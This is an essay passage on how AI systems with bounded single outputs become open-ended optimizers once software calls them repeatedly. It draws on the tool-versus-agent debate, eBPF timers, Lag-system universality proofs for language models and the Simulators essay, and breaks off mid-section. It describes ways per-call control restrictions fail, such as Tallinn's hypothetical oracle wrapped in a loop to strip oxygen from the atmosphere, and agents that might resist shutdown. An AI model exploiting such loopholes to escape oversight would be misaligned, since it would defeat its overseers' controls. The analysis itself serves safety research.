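# How AI systems with bounded outputs become open-ended optimizers when run in a loop

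## What a bounded output is and what repetition adds

An AI system has bounded outputs if, on every use, it takes an input, produces a result of limited size, and stops. Examples include a route planner that displays one route and a translation program that turns one page of French into one page of English. Anyone who wants more output has to call the system again.

People call such systems repeatedly and write software to make the calls for them. When each call receives the previous call's output, the calls together can do things that no single call could. A few thousand calls can carry out a very long computation or work towards a target for weeks, even though each output stays as small as its designers intended. This matters for AI safety because several well-known proposals for controlling powerful AI restrict the single call but don't specify who makes the next one.

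A step is one call of a restricted system. A loop calls that system repeatedly, giving it the results of earlier calls.

### Three ways to restrict a call

The simplest restricted system is a step function, a fixed rule that maps an input to an output and keeps nothing for next time. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote one in two lines of code in May 2011, during an email debate with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program uses a body of data to predict what would follow from a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction.

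A fixed plan is a finite list of actions that a system draws up once and does not revise. Karnofsky had Google Maps in mind, and later in the exchange he sketched a far more powerful version. That program goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed data set, scores the outcomes by how well they meet the user's request, and displays the highest-scoring action on a screen. It does a lot of optimization, but only once and over a finite list.

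The remaining form is a program that is certain to stop. It may do a lot of work first, and it may contain loops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, so engineers who need certainty accept only restricted kinds of programs, such as those in which the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Karnofsky applied the same idea to self-improving AI. He disagreed with the many people who thought it would have to end in an autonomous agent, because a programmer could run the process for a set number of rounds and then take out a new, better tool.

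### Tools, oracles and services

Karnofsky (2012) turned the emails into a public argument in GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit trying to work out how to give a superhuman AI harmless goals. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine. He distinguished a tool from an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and the next-best actions, while the agent carries out the action.

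On this account, the program is safe because it stops after calculating a route, and a person who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no instruction to bring anything about in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to distort its report to bring about a particular result. It also doesn't gather data on its own, though it can display a suggestion to gather more if that would help.

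A closely related idea is the oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They found that even this restriction leaves considerable problems of control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. According to Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, if a genie receives a new command whenever it finishes the last one, having to wait for commands no longer restrains it.

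Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, criticized the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that humans often can't check a superhuman planner's useful plans, so the program must also choose how to explain them, which raises the question of what standard it should use. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. The reply satisfies the request because it leads to the disease being eliminated at no cost. This objection applies even without a loop, because a two-sentence reply can still have unbounded effects on the person who reads it.

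Tallinn raised a different objection in the 2011 emails. He granted that an oracle might be harmless on its own, but argued that such a system is unstable because anyone can connect a trivial "master" program to it and create a powerful optimizer. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere, while the oracle still only answers queries. Asked whether adding such a main loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded human. He doubted how much the loop could achieve, but more or less conceded that a few lines of code would turn the oracle into an agent.

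He did think that few people would want to write them. Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which he called neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. This prediction has held up poorly, since engineers who build self-driving cars do just that. Yudkowsky had already noted that most software never waits for approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a trading program places orders in microseconds.

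Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two general reasons why people turn tools into agents. One is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed, and the gain from removing the overseer grows as the algorithm gets better. The human role in chess shrank in a similar way. In contests between teams of humans and programs, the human at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

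Gwern's other reason is that agency improves thinking. A system that can choose which data to look at next, or how long to compute, will often learn more from less data or computation. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can refrain from acting where action does not help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain, which is a strong assumption where a single mistake could do serious harm. The economic argument does not depend on this assumption and seems stronger.

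K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the most systematic defence of the restricted call. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, which typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would still just turn one text into another and then stop.

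Drexler's account is useful here because it places self-improvement in AI research and development as a whole, whereas many writers had pictured a single agent that rewrites its own code. Research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and laying out chips. Bounded services can take over these tasks one after another, and their products go into the next generation of services. AI can then keep improving without any component modifying itself. Drexler expects this feedback to tighten until the pace has "no obvious limits", so the process that runs between the services is open-ended even though each service is bounded. He also thinks people could readily control it.

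Drexler writes that seeking power or resources would only get in the way of a translation service, but that the human organizations using such services might pursue them eagerly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's advice, or on another's implementation of it, will eventually lose the job, and that the remaining services may well be given an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. They disagreed about the overseer that allocates work among the services. Ngo thought it would need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out complex plans, and guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. That may be possible, but something would still have to call those services.

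### The parts of a loop

Besides the step, a loop has four parts. The caller is the program, timer, user or institution that starts the next call. Carried state is the information kept from one call to the next. The evaluator is the test, score or judgement that determines which results people or programs keep and build on. The stopping rule is the condition under which the caller stops making calls. Some loops lack an evaluator or a stopping rule, and much of their behaviour depends on which is missing.

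Tallinn's example has a step, a caller, an evaluator and carried state, but no stopping rule. The step is the oracle's answer to one query, and the caller is the master program. The evaluator is the oxygen level, which the oracle uses to rank the packets. The master program hardly needs a memory of its own, because the atmosphere and the machines on the network carry the effects of every earlier packet.

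State carried by the world is easy to overlook because the step itself may have no memory. In Gwern's everyday example of Google Maps, the planner recommends routes, drivers follow them, and their cars change the traffic on which the next recommendation depends. Someone could read all of the planner's code without finding where yesterday's advice affects today's.

Karnofsky described a loop with a stopping rule when he imagined how a greedy owner would use a superhuman planner. The owner would modify the prediction function and have it calculate an action that takes over the world. If the action was fast enough and certain enough, the program would display it and stop; otherwise it would modify the function again and repeat. This rule ends the loop on success but sets no limit on failed attempts. In the 2012 post, he allowed self-improvement to stop either after a set number of rounds or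 at a set threshold of intelligence, as if the two were much the same. Only the set number of rounds guarantees that the process ends, because the threshold stops it only once the system has reached that level of intelligence, which may never happen.

### A number that may change by one

A toy example shows what each part contributes. Suppose the step takes a whole number and returns one that differs from it by at most 1. The score is highest at 1,000 and falls evenly on both sides, so 999 and 1,001 each score one point lower. The step compares going down one, staying, and going up one, then returns the number with the best score. The caller starts it at 0 and passes each result back in.

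The results are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the loop reaches 1,000 after 1,000 calls. Each call changes the number by at most 1 and has a horizon of one, meaning that it looks only one move ahead.

Now suppose the caller supplies 0 every time instead of carrying the state forward. The step and the score are unchanged, but each of a thousand calls returns 1.

If the loop has its memory back but no score, it has no basis for choosing a direction, so suppose each call moves it up or down by 1 on a coin toss. The average squared distance from the start then grows by exactly 1 with each call, so after 1,000 calls the typical distance is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. The loop is as likely to be below zero as above it. The chance that it is at 1,000 is one in 2 to the power of 1,000, since every step would have to go up.

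In another variant, the coin-tossing step stays the same, but the caller now does the scoring. The caller keeps a proposal only if it scores better than the current number. Half of the proposals fail, so the loop takes about 2,000 calls on average, but it still ends at 1,000. An engineer who examined only the step would find a coin toss and no target, because the direction comes entirely from which proposals the caller keeps.

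### Three things a loop may add

People who worry about loops and people who dismiss the worry are often thinking of different things that a loop might add. A loop may add unlimited total computation, even though each call is limited. It may add the pursuit of a target over a long time. Or it may add open-ended optimization, which means selecting actions or results by a criterion, round after round, with no fixed stopping point because there is always a better result to pursue.

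Unlimited computation does not imply either kind of pursuit. The coin-tossing loop without a score can run forever, through ever larger numbers, without pursuing anything. It does need a memory that can grow. If the carried state has only a fixed number of possible values, and the step involves no chance or new input, the loop must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. A proof that a system can compute anything a computer can is therefore no evidence that it will pursue a goal. Pursuit also doesn't require much computation, since a thermostat holds a room at one temperature for decades with almost none.

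The two kinds of pursuit can differ only in their score. When the toy loop reaches 1,000, both neighbours score worse. Without a stopping rule, it keeps computing, but every later call returns 1,000 again. Now suppose the score is the number itself, so bigger is always better, and the step limit of 1, the caller and the memory are unchanged. The first thousand calls still return 1 through 1,000, but the next returns 1,001. Someone who watched only the first thousand calls could not tell the two loops apart.

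All these versions obey the restriction on the step, which limits how fast the number can move. If one call can move the number by at most *d*, then *n* calls can move it by at most *n* times *d*. A per-call limit, meaning any restriction on what one call may compute, output or do, fixes *d* but not *n*. The loop reaches 1,000 in 100 calls if the step can be as large as 10, and in 1,000 calls if the limit is 1. Keeping the number below 700 for good requires a cumulative limit, such as a budget of 600 calls in total, or a change to the score or the memory.

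In real systems, *d* and *n* are harder to determine. A call's effect may depend on what earlier calls left behind, and the caller may be a forgotten timer or a police department with a yearly budget. Even if every call obeys its limit, we still have to ask what limits their total effect. This question applies to Scientist AI (a predictor without memory) and the software around it, as well as to the two thousand short coding sessions that built a C compiler.

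## eBPF programs that are proved to stop and still run indefinitely

A real example of steps that must pass a check before they run is eBPF (originally short for Extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a part of the Linux operating system. It lets users load their own small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system that shares out the processor and memory. Each program is attached to a chosen point in the kernel and runs when something happens there, such as the arrival of a network packet. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that include balancing network traffic, dropping the packets of an attack and measuring the performance of other software.

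A faulty program inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. One that never finishes lets an attacker deny service to everyone else, as Corbet (2018) noted in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*. Linux therefore runs a checker, called the verifier, on every eBPF program before accepting it.

The verifier traces the program one instruction at a time and records the range of values that each variable could have. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. Every branch has to reach an end. Turing proved that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it stops. The verifier instead counts the instructions it has examined and rejects the program if the count passes a fixed limit, so it also rejects some harmless programs. Karellen (2019) called this unfortunate but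 no argument against verifiers, in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN.

### From 4,096 instructions to 31 million

At first, an eBPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. To repeat a step ten times, programmers had the compiler copy its code ten times. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, kernel version 5.2 raised the limit to a million instructions, and version 5.3 allowed loops with a known maximum number of iterations. The higher instruction limit applies only to privileged users. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* still lists a limit of 4,096 for everyone else.

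Loops use up the million instructions quickly because the verifier generally checks them one iteration at a time. A loop of a thousand instructions that runs a thousand times reaches the limit. Programmers can get further by splitting the work with tail calls, in which one program ends by handing over to another. The verifier checks each program separately, so each has its own million. The kernel limits how many tail calls can be chained. Isovalent, which builds networking software on eBPF, puts that limit at 31, or about 31 million instructions in total. In theory, that is enough for Clang, a compiler of about 26 million instructions.

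eBPF Chirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains that version 5.17 added a helper function to repeat a block of code up to about 8 million times, outside the million-instruction limit. This allows a lot of computation, but the amount is still bounded.

### A timer that restarts itself

Timers, which arrived in version 5.15, have no such limit. An eBPF program can have the kernel run one of its functions after a delay, and that function can set the timer again before returning. eBPF Docs' *eBPF timers* describes the result as a function "running endlessly after just a single trigger event".

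The kernel's developers knew this before they added the feature. In *bpf*, an email thread about the first draft, Høiland-Jørgensen (2021) asked whether timers would make it possible to create a "BPF daemon", a program that stays in the background indefinitely, and Starovoitov (2021) confirmed that they would. Høiland-Jørgensen added that a buggy or malicious program could spin forever by setting very short timers, and asked how anyone would stop it. Starovoitov answered that this was already possible without timers, and that deleting the timer's entry from memory would cancel the timer.

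For years, programmers had already run eBPF programs repeatedly by attaching them to periodic performance measurements or by having ordinary software outside the kernel call them on a schedule. Now an eBPF program could arrange its own next call.

The verifier at first rejected functions that set a timer for themselves, because they look just like functions that call themselves without end. In the letter accompanying a later draft, Starovoitov explained that the developers had to make the verifier "smarter" so that it would accept this pattern. There was some reason to reject it, since the pattern can go on forever, but each run ends, and the rule applies only to single runs.

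The same draft fixed a problem a reviewer had found, in which a timer stayed active after the user detached its program. Timers now belong to a map, eBPF's name for a table in kernel memory that persists between runs. The kernel cancels the map's timers once no software outside the kernel holds a reference to the map.

### The Game of Life, one round every two seconds

In *eBPF's Abilities and Limitations*, Isovalent engineers Rice and Fastabend (2024) used timers to argue that eBPF can compute anything. They showed an eBPF version of John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. In every round, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The player chooses only the starting pattern.

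The program stores its 64-by-64 grid in a map. A network packet sent to a particular port triggers the first round. The program copies the current grid, goes through all 4,096 cells to work out which will be alive next, and stores the new grid in the map. eBPF can't display anything, so the program also sends a copy to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which draws the grid. It then sets a two-second timer and ends. When the timer goes off, the kernel runs the function again on the grid in the map.

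Rice and Fastabend also estimated how many rounds a single program could run if it wrote out every round in full. Even at one instruction per cell, a million instructions would cover only about 250 rounds. With the timer, the game passes that number in a little over eight minutes and keeps running.

In this loop, the round is the step, the timer is the caller and the map holds the carried state, which is the only input and output of the function the timer runs. The loop has no stopping rule. It also has no evaluator, because the program doesn't rank one grid above another, so repeating the step adds computation but not a target.

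### Kleene's normal form theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene had shown in the 1930s why steps that always stop need not restrict what a loop can compute. His normal form theorem says that every computable function *f* can be written as

*f*(*x*) = U(μ*t* T(*e*, *x*, *t*))

Here *x* is the input, *e* is a number that identifies the program, and *t* is a number that encodes a possible step-by-step record of a complete run. T checks whether *t* is the record of program *e* running on input *x* and stopping. U extracts the program's output from the record. The symbol μ means trying *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returning the first number that passes T's check.

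Suppose a program keeps subtracting 2 from its input until it reaches exactly 0, then reports how many subtractions it made. On input 6, the record is 6, 4, 2, 0. T only has to check that the list starts with 6, that each later entry is 2 less than the one before, and that the list ends at 0. U then counts the subtractions and returns 3. On input 7, the program goes past 0 and never stops. No list can pass the check, so the search never stops either.

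T and U always finish, and both need only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Only μ might run forever, and all it does is add one to *t* and test T again. A timer could do this search by running T once per call and keeping *t* in a map.

T always finishes, but longer records take longer to check, and eventually one would need more than a million instructions. The usual solution is to save a half-finished computation and advance it a little on each call. A Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Turing described in 1936, works this way. Each move reads one cell of a tape, writes one symbol and shifts by one place, which takes about the same effort however long the computation has been running. A small step with a fixed limit is therefore enough, provided that the calls continue and the tape can grow.

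### How far the claim of Turing completeness holds

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Isovalent argues that eBPF is Turing complete because it can run the Game of Life, which is itself Turing complete.

Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* defines the game on an infinite grid, where it is Turing complete. The demonstration has only 4,096 cells, so it can run forever but can't compute everything a Turing machine can. It must eventually start repeating itself, although the number of possible patterns has more than 1,200 digits.

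A larger map helps, but programmers have to declare a map's maximum size when they create it. Defenders of the claim can reply that every physical computer has limited memory, and people still call Python Turing complete. That comparison is only partly fair, because Python's definition sets no memory limit. The same Python program can use more memory on a bigger machine, whereas an eBPF programmer has to declare a bigger map. Rice and Fastabend note that some maps can be as large as the machine's memory allows. If a computation fits into that memory, a programmer can choose a suitable map and use the timer to run as many rounds as the computation needs.

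The other objection concerns the verified programs on their own. A reader called excors, replying to Karellen, pointed out that if the verifier accepts only programs that stop, there must be some computation that also stops but that no accepted program performs. In the standard proof, each program maps a whole number to a whole number, and the accepted programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule "run program *n* on the input *n* and add 1 to the result" always gives an answer, because every accepted program stops. But its answer differs from program 1's on input 1, from program 2's on input 2, and so on, so no accepted program computes it. Raising the limit from a million instructions to a billion would not change this.

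So the verified language is not Turing complete. With a timer and a large enough map, it is about as universal as any physical computer, which is probably all Rice and Fastabend meant. Their slides include the line "This is not a computer science class", and they asked the audience whether eBPF can handle arbitrarily complex tasks. The same issue applies to language models, which also need outside memory and repeated calls to compute without limit.

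### What the limit protects

The verifier's limit still serves its purpose, which is to restrict how long one run can hold the processor. The kernel can pause an ordinary application after a short turn on the processor and resume it later, but an eBPF program has to give the processor back by itself. If it took too long, network connections would stall and applications would freeze. Isovalent gives this as the reason for both the verifier's limit and the limit on tail calls.

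Timers leave this protection in place. In the Game of Life, the processor is free for other work between rounds, and the millionth round takes no longer than the first. The total processor time still keeps growing. If a round takes a thousandth of a second, the program uses about 43 seconds of processor time in a day and more than four hours in a year. The timer's delay can also be zero, in which case the kernel starts the next run as soon as it has dealt with critical work. A loop like that could use much more of the processor while every run still passed the check.

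Loops inside a single run are the bigger threat to the protection. While eBPF had no loops, the verifier examined at least as many instructions as any run could execute, so its limit also capped the running time, as developers recorded at the bpfconf meeting (2019). With the helper that repeats a block 8 million times, the limit no longer caps the running time. If the block came close to a million instructions, one run could execute several trillion and keep a processor busy for many minutes. The run would still end, as the verifier had established, but far too late for anyone waiting for the processor.

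To stop the Game of Life after 1,000 rounds, a programmer could keep a count in the map and not restart the timer once the count reached 1,000. The kernel doesn't require this, so the verifier doesn't check for it. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, instead charges for each instruction.

### A Turing machine that needs someone to click

The caller doesn't have to be software. In 2017, Tom Wildenhain presented a Turing machine made entirely of PowerPoint animations at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017), it reads its program from a punched card on the slide and can run any code, though very slowly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024) counts 1,600 animations and 700 shapes. Like the 64-by-64 grid, the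 presentation has a fixed amount of memory because its number of shapes is fixed, so a longer computation would need a larger presentation.

Animations in this machine run when someone clicks on the slide. Only one thing is available to click at any moment, so the person makes no choices and could be replaced by a motor that taps the mouse button. Gwern's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that such a user contributes no logic or computing power, but counts the machine as a less satisfying example because it still needs one.

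The PowerPoint file contains no endless loop, and a person has to click to advance each step. The person can stop clicking but has no say over what the machine computes, even though each click looks like human approval to someone watching the presentation. CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, also used to need mouse clicks as a clock. According to Gwern, this was apparently no longer necessary in the Chrome browser by February 2026, and someone had built a working computer processor in CSS that runs without any clicks.

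## Language models that compute anything by predicting one token at a time

A language model predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window, and it keeps nothing from one prediction to the next. Each prediction therefore has a bounded input and a bounded output.

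To get a whole sentence, ordinary software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and calls the model again on the longer text. Computer scientists call this autoregressive decoding. If the text is "The capital of France", the software might append "is", then "Paris", then a full stop. The software is the caller, and the growing text is the carried state. The loop usually stops when the model produces a special halt token or the text reaches a maximum length.

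A language model can run repeatedly on its own output because its input and output are both made of tokens. A program that takes a photograph and returns the word "cat" can't do this, because its output isn't an image.

### A machine that reads at one end and writes at the other

In 1963 the logician Hao Wang described a simple machine, the Lag system, that works in nearly the same way. It has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, appends the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. It halts if no rule matches or if a rule produces a halt symbol.

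Take a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time and has four rules: aa gives b, ab gives a, ba gives a, and bb gives b. Start it on the string aab. The first two symbols are aa, so it appends b and deletes the first a, which leaves abb. That string begins with ab, so it appends a and deletes the first a, leaving bba. The run continues like this:

aab → abb → bba → bab → aba → baa → aaa → aab

After seven steps the string is aab again. The same string always leads to the same next string, so the machine repeats this cycle and never halts.

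Each of these rules appends one symbol while the machine deletes one, so the string always has three symbols. There are only eight such strings, and a machine with eight possible memory states can't compute much. If we change one rule so that aa gives bb, the first step turns aab into abbb, which has four symbols. The string reaches five symbols after nine steps and nine symbols after 25 steps.

It also never stops growing. When an a stands between two b's, the machine reads it twice, first as the second symbol of a pair and then as the first, and appends an a each time. The two new a's are side by side, so they trigger the longer rule when they reach the front. The a's can't run out, because the machine always appends another a when it reads an a followed by a b.

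### From a Turing machine to 2,027 rules

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses Lag systems to show that an existing language model can carry out any computation. Schuurmans had shown in 2023 that a model connected to an external memory can do this, but that proof relied on extra software that interpreted the model's outputs and did part of the computing. The 2024 proof needs only a slightly extended decoding loop.

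The proof first turns a Turing machine into a Lag system. The string holds the contents of the tape, and one of its symbols also records the head's position and the machine's state. In most steps the first symbol moves to the end unchanged, so the string rotates. When the symbol marking the head reaches the front, a rule rewrites it.

Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols and replaces the left one, so a symbol can easily take over the head from its neighbour on the right. Moving the head left this way takes 2*n* steps on a string of *n* symbols. Moving it right is harder because the rules can pass information only leftwards. The system sends markers leftwards around the whole circle until one reaches the right-hand neighbour. Two of the markers travel at different speeds, which lets the system detect when the slower one has arrived. A move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps.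 On a string of 100 symbols, the head needs 200 steps to move left and 980,400 to move right.

If the head moves past the end of the used tape, a rule appends two symbols instead of one, which adds a blank cell. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that the system would not be universal without such rules, because the string could never grow.

They applied this method to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The one they chose has only 15 states and two tape symbols. The resulting Lag system has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules append two symbols.

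The last part of the proof was an experiment on gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google model. The researchers put the complete list of rules into a system prompt, fixed text that comes before every input. Each call gave the model this prompt and two symbols, and the model had to return the one or two symbols that the matching rule appends. They tested all 2,027 cases, and the model got every one right. This finite check covers computations of any length, because each call contains only the prompt and two symbols, however long the string has become.

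### The same result without training

The 2024 paper ended with a conjecture that almost any language model is a universal computer before it is trained, which its authors admitted was extreme. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this conjecture in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*.

The researchers used a trained model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. They switched to it after Google deprecated a Gemini model that had passed an earlier check, which meant outsiders could no longer verify that result. They also had a smaller Lag system, with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and 14 of those rules append two symbols. An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, Llama carried out all 1,857 rules correctly. The search used the number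 of failed rules as its evaluator, but the computer it produced has no evaluator.

The researchers then tested networks with random weights, which they never trained. A random network can't follow written instructions, so they trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to handle its input and output. The encoder turns each symbol into a list of numbers for the random network, and the decoder turns the random network's output back into a symbol. They trained this pair on all 1,857 rules for up to 20,000 rounds. They tried three designs, including one based on attention, the mechanism central to current language models, with 30 random starting points for each. Once the lists were 64 numbers long, every run succeeded.

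The encoder and decoder contribute a lot here. They learned from the complete set of rules, and their code for 249 symbols contains nearly 16,000 numbers. The outputs of all the rules fit in about 15,000 bits, so the code has ample room for the whole rule table. A sceptic could say that the researchers moved the training out of the language model and into the code. However, the encoder handles only one symbol at a time, so the random network has to combine the two symbols that each rule takes as input. The experiment seems to show that a random network is good enough to use as a component of a computer, not that it already contained the rules.

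The 2024 paper offers a simpler reason to think that universality doesn't come from training. It proves that a plain table listing the one or two symbols that follow each pair of symbols is enough for universal computation. A clerk could carry out the same computation with a printed copy of the table and a long strip of paper. As in Kleene's theorem, each step can be very simple if the loop can continue and the memory can grow.

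Training makes the loop's existing computational power easier to use by increasing what Lewandowski and colleagues call programmability, which is how easily a user can get the system to do a particular computation. People can program a trained model in English, whereas a random model needs a specially fitted code.

More boldly, the researchers argue that because language models are universal, their failures at planning or logic in studies can't come from inherent computational limits and must come from not finding the right prompt. This is true in principle but not very informative, because it applies equally to the printed table, which nobody would expect to plan. A suitable prompt may be too long to find, or the computation may take too many steps to finish.

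### What the proofs assume

Both proofs use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. The computations in the proofs are so long that if one step in a million went wrong, a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols would fail more than half the time.

The proofs also assume that the string can grow without limit, which it can't do inside the model. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with only a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. Like the three-symbol Lag system, such a model must eventually halt or repeat itself.

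The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, therefore has to store the string. In standard decoding, the context window holds the most recent tokens, and older ones drop out for good once the text is too long. In the proofs, the window starts at the beginning of the string and moves along one symbol at a time, while the outputs are added to the far end, so the model eventually reads everything it writes. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this "might seem peculiar", since the model was originally trained to predict the token directly after its window.

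What a system can compute depends partly on the software that manages the model's context. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) kept the model fixed and compared ways of managing that context. Coding assistants often replace old text with a short summary when the window fills up. If that summary is the only memory, the system is no more powerful than a finite-state machine and can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are the same. If the software appends one token per step to a queue, as in Lag systems with no rule that appends more than one, the system's memory is limited to the length of its input. If the software can append two tokens per step, the system can be universal.

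Cui and colleagues also criticize many earlier proofs that language models are universal, because those proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model of fixed size. The Lag system proofs avoid this problem. But Cui and colleagues add that if the surrounding software can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does. Many AI agents can run Python, so whether the model alone is universal hardly matters for them.

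The proofs also show that allowing only one new symbol per call, or capping the length of the string, takes away universality but doesn't guarantee that the process ends. The loop that starts from aab obeys both limits and runs forever. A cap on the total number of calls would end every run.

### Predictors that write characters with goals

Universality does not give the loop a target. The same 1,857 rules will calculate digits of pi, sort a list of names or repeat the same steps forever, depending on the starting string. If that string contains a program that searches for the best move in chess, the process pursues a target that is not in any of the rules.

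Nobody has to write such a program for a language model, because its training texts are full of people with goals. In the essay *Simulators* (September 2022), the pseudonymous writer janus used this to explain how a predictor without goals could produce goal-directed behaviour. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had debated whether an agent, a genie or an oracle would be the safest design, and janus replied that models like GPT are none of these.

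Training compares each of a language model's predictions with the next token of an existing text. The model's own outputs don't become part of that text, and nobody scores what they lead to. Training therefore gives the model no reason to steer the text, for example towards passages that are easier to predict. It doesn't reward true answers either, since an accurate predictor of human writing has to reproduce human mistakes.

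After training, people feed a language model's outputs back into it, and the text develops over time. If the text opens with a smuggler planning to cross a border, the likely continuation is a plan, and then the smuggler's response when the plan goes wrong. The character behaves as if it had a goal, but the model, which janus calls the simulator, will just as readily continue with the smuggler's arrest or end the scene. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern people with aims but have none themselves, and to the rule of the Game of Life, which is distinct from the patterns that move across the grid.

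One predictor can therefore produce characters with any goals, including opposite goals in the same scene, so examining the model for a single fixed goal could miss the goals that appear once the loop runs. The argument also matters for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor meant to have no goals of its own.

A rival description treats the model itself as an agent that only wants to play roles. janus objected that such an agent should also want texts that are easier to predict and should resist being switched off, and that training rewards neither. This is a good reason not to assume that the model is such an agent, but it doesn't rule out the possibility. We can infer from the training method what a perfect predictor would do, but we have to study a real network to learn what goals it picked up during training.

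Yudkowsky raised a different problem, that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two factors. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factor the number. A very good predictor may thus need abilities that no character in its texts has, and the word "simulator" could make people underestimate it. Defenders of the word reply that it describes how the text develops in the loop, not what happens inside the network. This answers the complaint about the word but not the concern about hidden abilities.

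Some of the essay's evidence was also weaker than it looked. To show that a predictor can outperform the examples it learned from, janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions in games and control tasks, and said it achieved top results after learning from random behaviour. Researchers who trained it on random behaviour from simulated robots found that it reached only 4 percent of the performance it achieved with expert examples.

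The biggest limitation today is that companies no longer train their models only on prediction, so the premise that nobody scores what the outputs lead to is false. They add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The loop now runs during training, with an evaluator at the end, so training optimizes over the whole answer instead of one token at a time.

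How far this moves a model away from pure prediction depends partly on a penalty that many training methods include for departing from the original predictor. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the predictor gave to answer *x*, *r*(*x*) is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one scores 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, the better answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, much as if someone had given the predictor a hint. In the discussion of the essay, janus noted that AI companies were using far smaller values, such as 0.001. At that value the ratio has 435 digits, so the trained model would practically always give the higher-scoring answer. Training usually stops well before it reaches this ideal, and how much of the original predictor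 remains has to be measured for each model.

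## Receding-horizon control, in which a short plan is made again at every step

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is a loop with an explicit target. A computer plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the result and then plans again from there. The end of the plan moves forward each time, as the horizon does for someone walking towards it. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used the method since the 1980s, and engineers later applied it to power systems and self-driving cars.

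The planner needs a model that predicts what each action will do, and a cost function that assigns a number to each situation and action. In a refinery, the cost might grow with the gap between a temperature and its set value, and with how far the valves move. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over its horizon. One round of planning is the step, a clock in the control software is the caller, and the cost function is the evaluator. The plant holds most of the carried state, which the sensors read before each new plan.

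### A two-step plan, made once or made repeatedly

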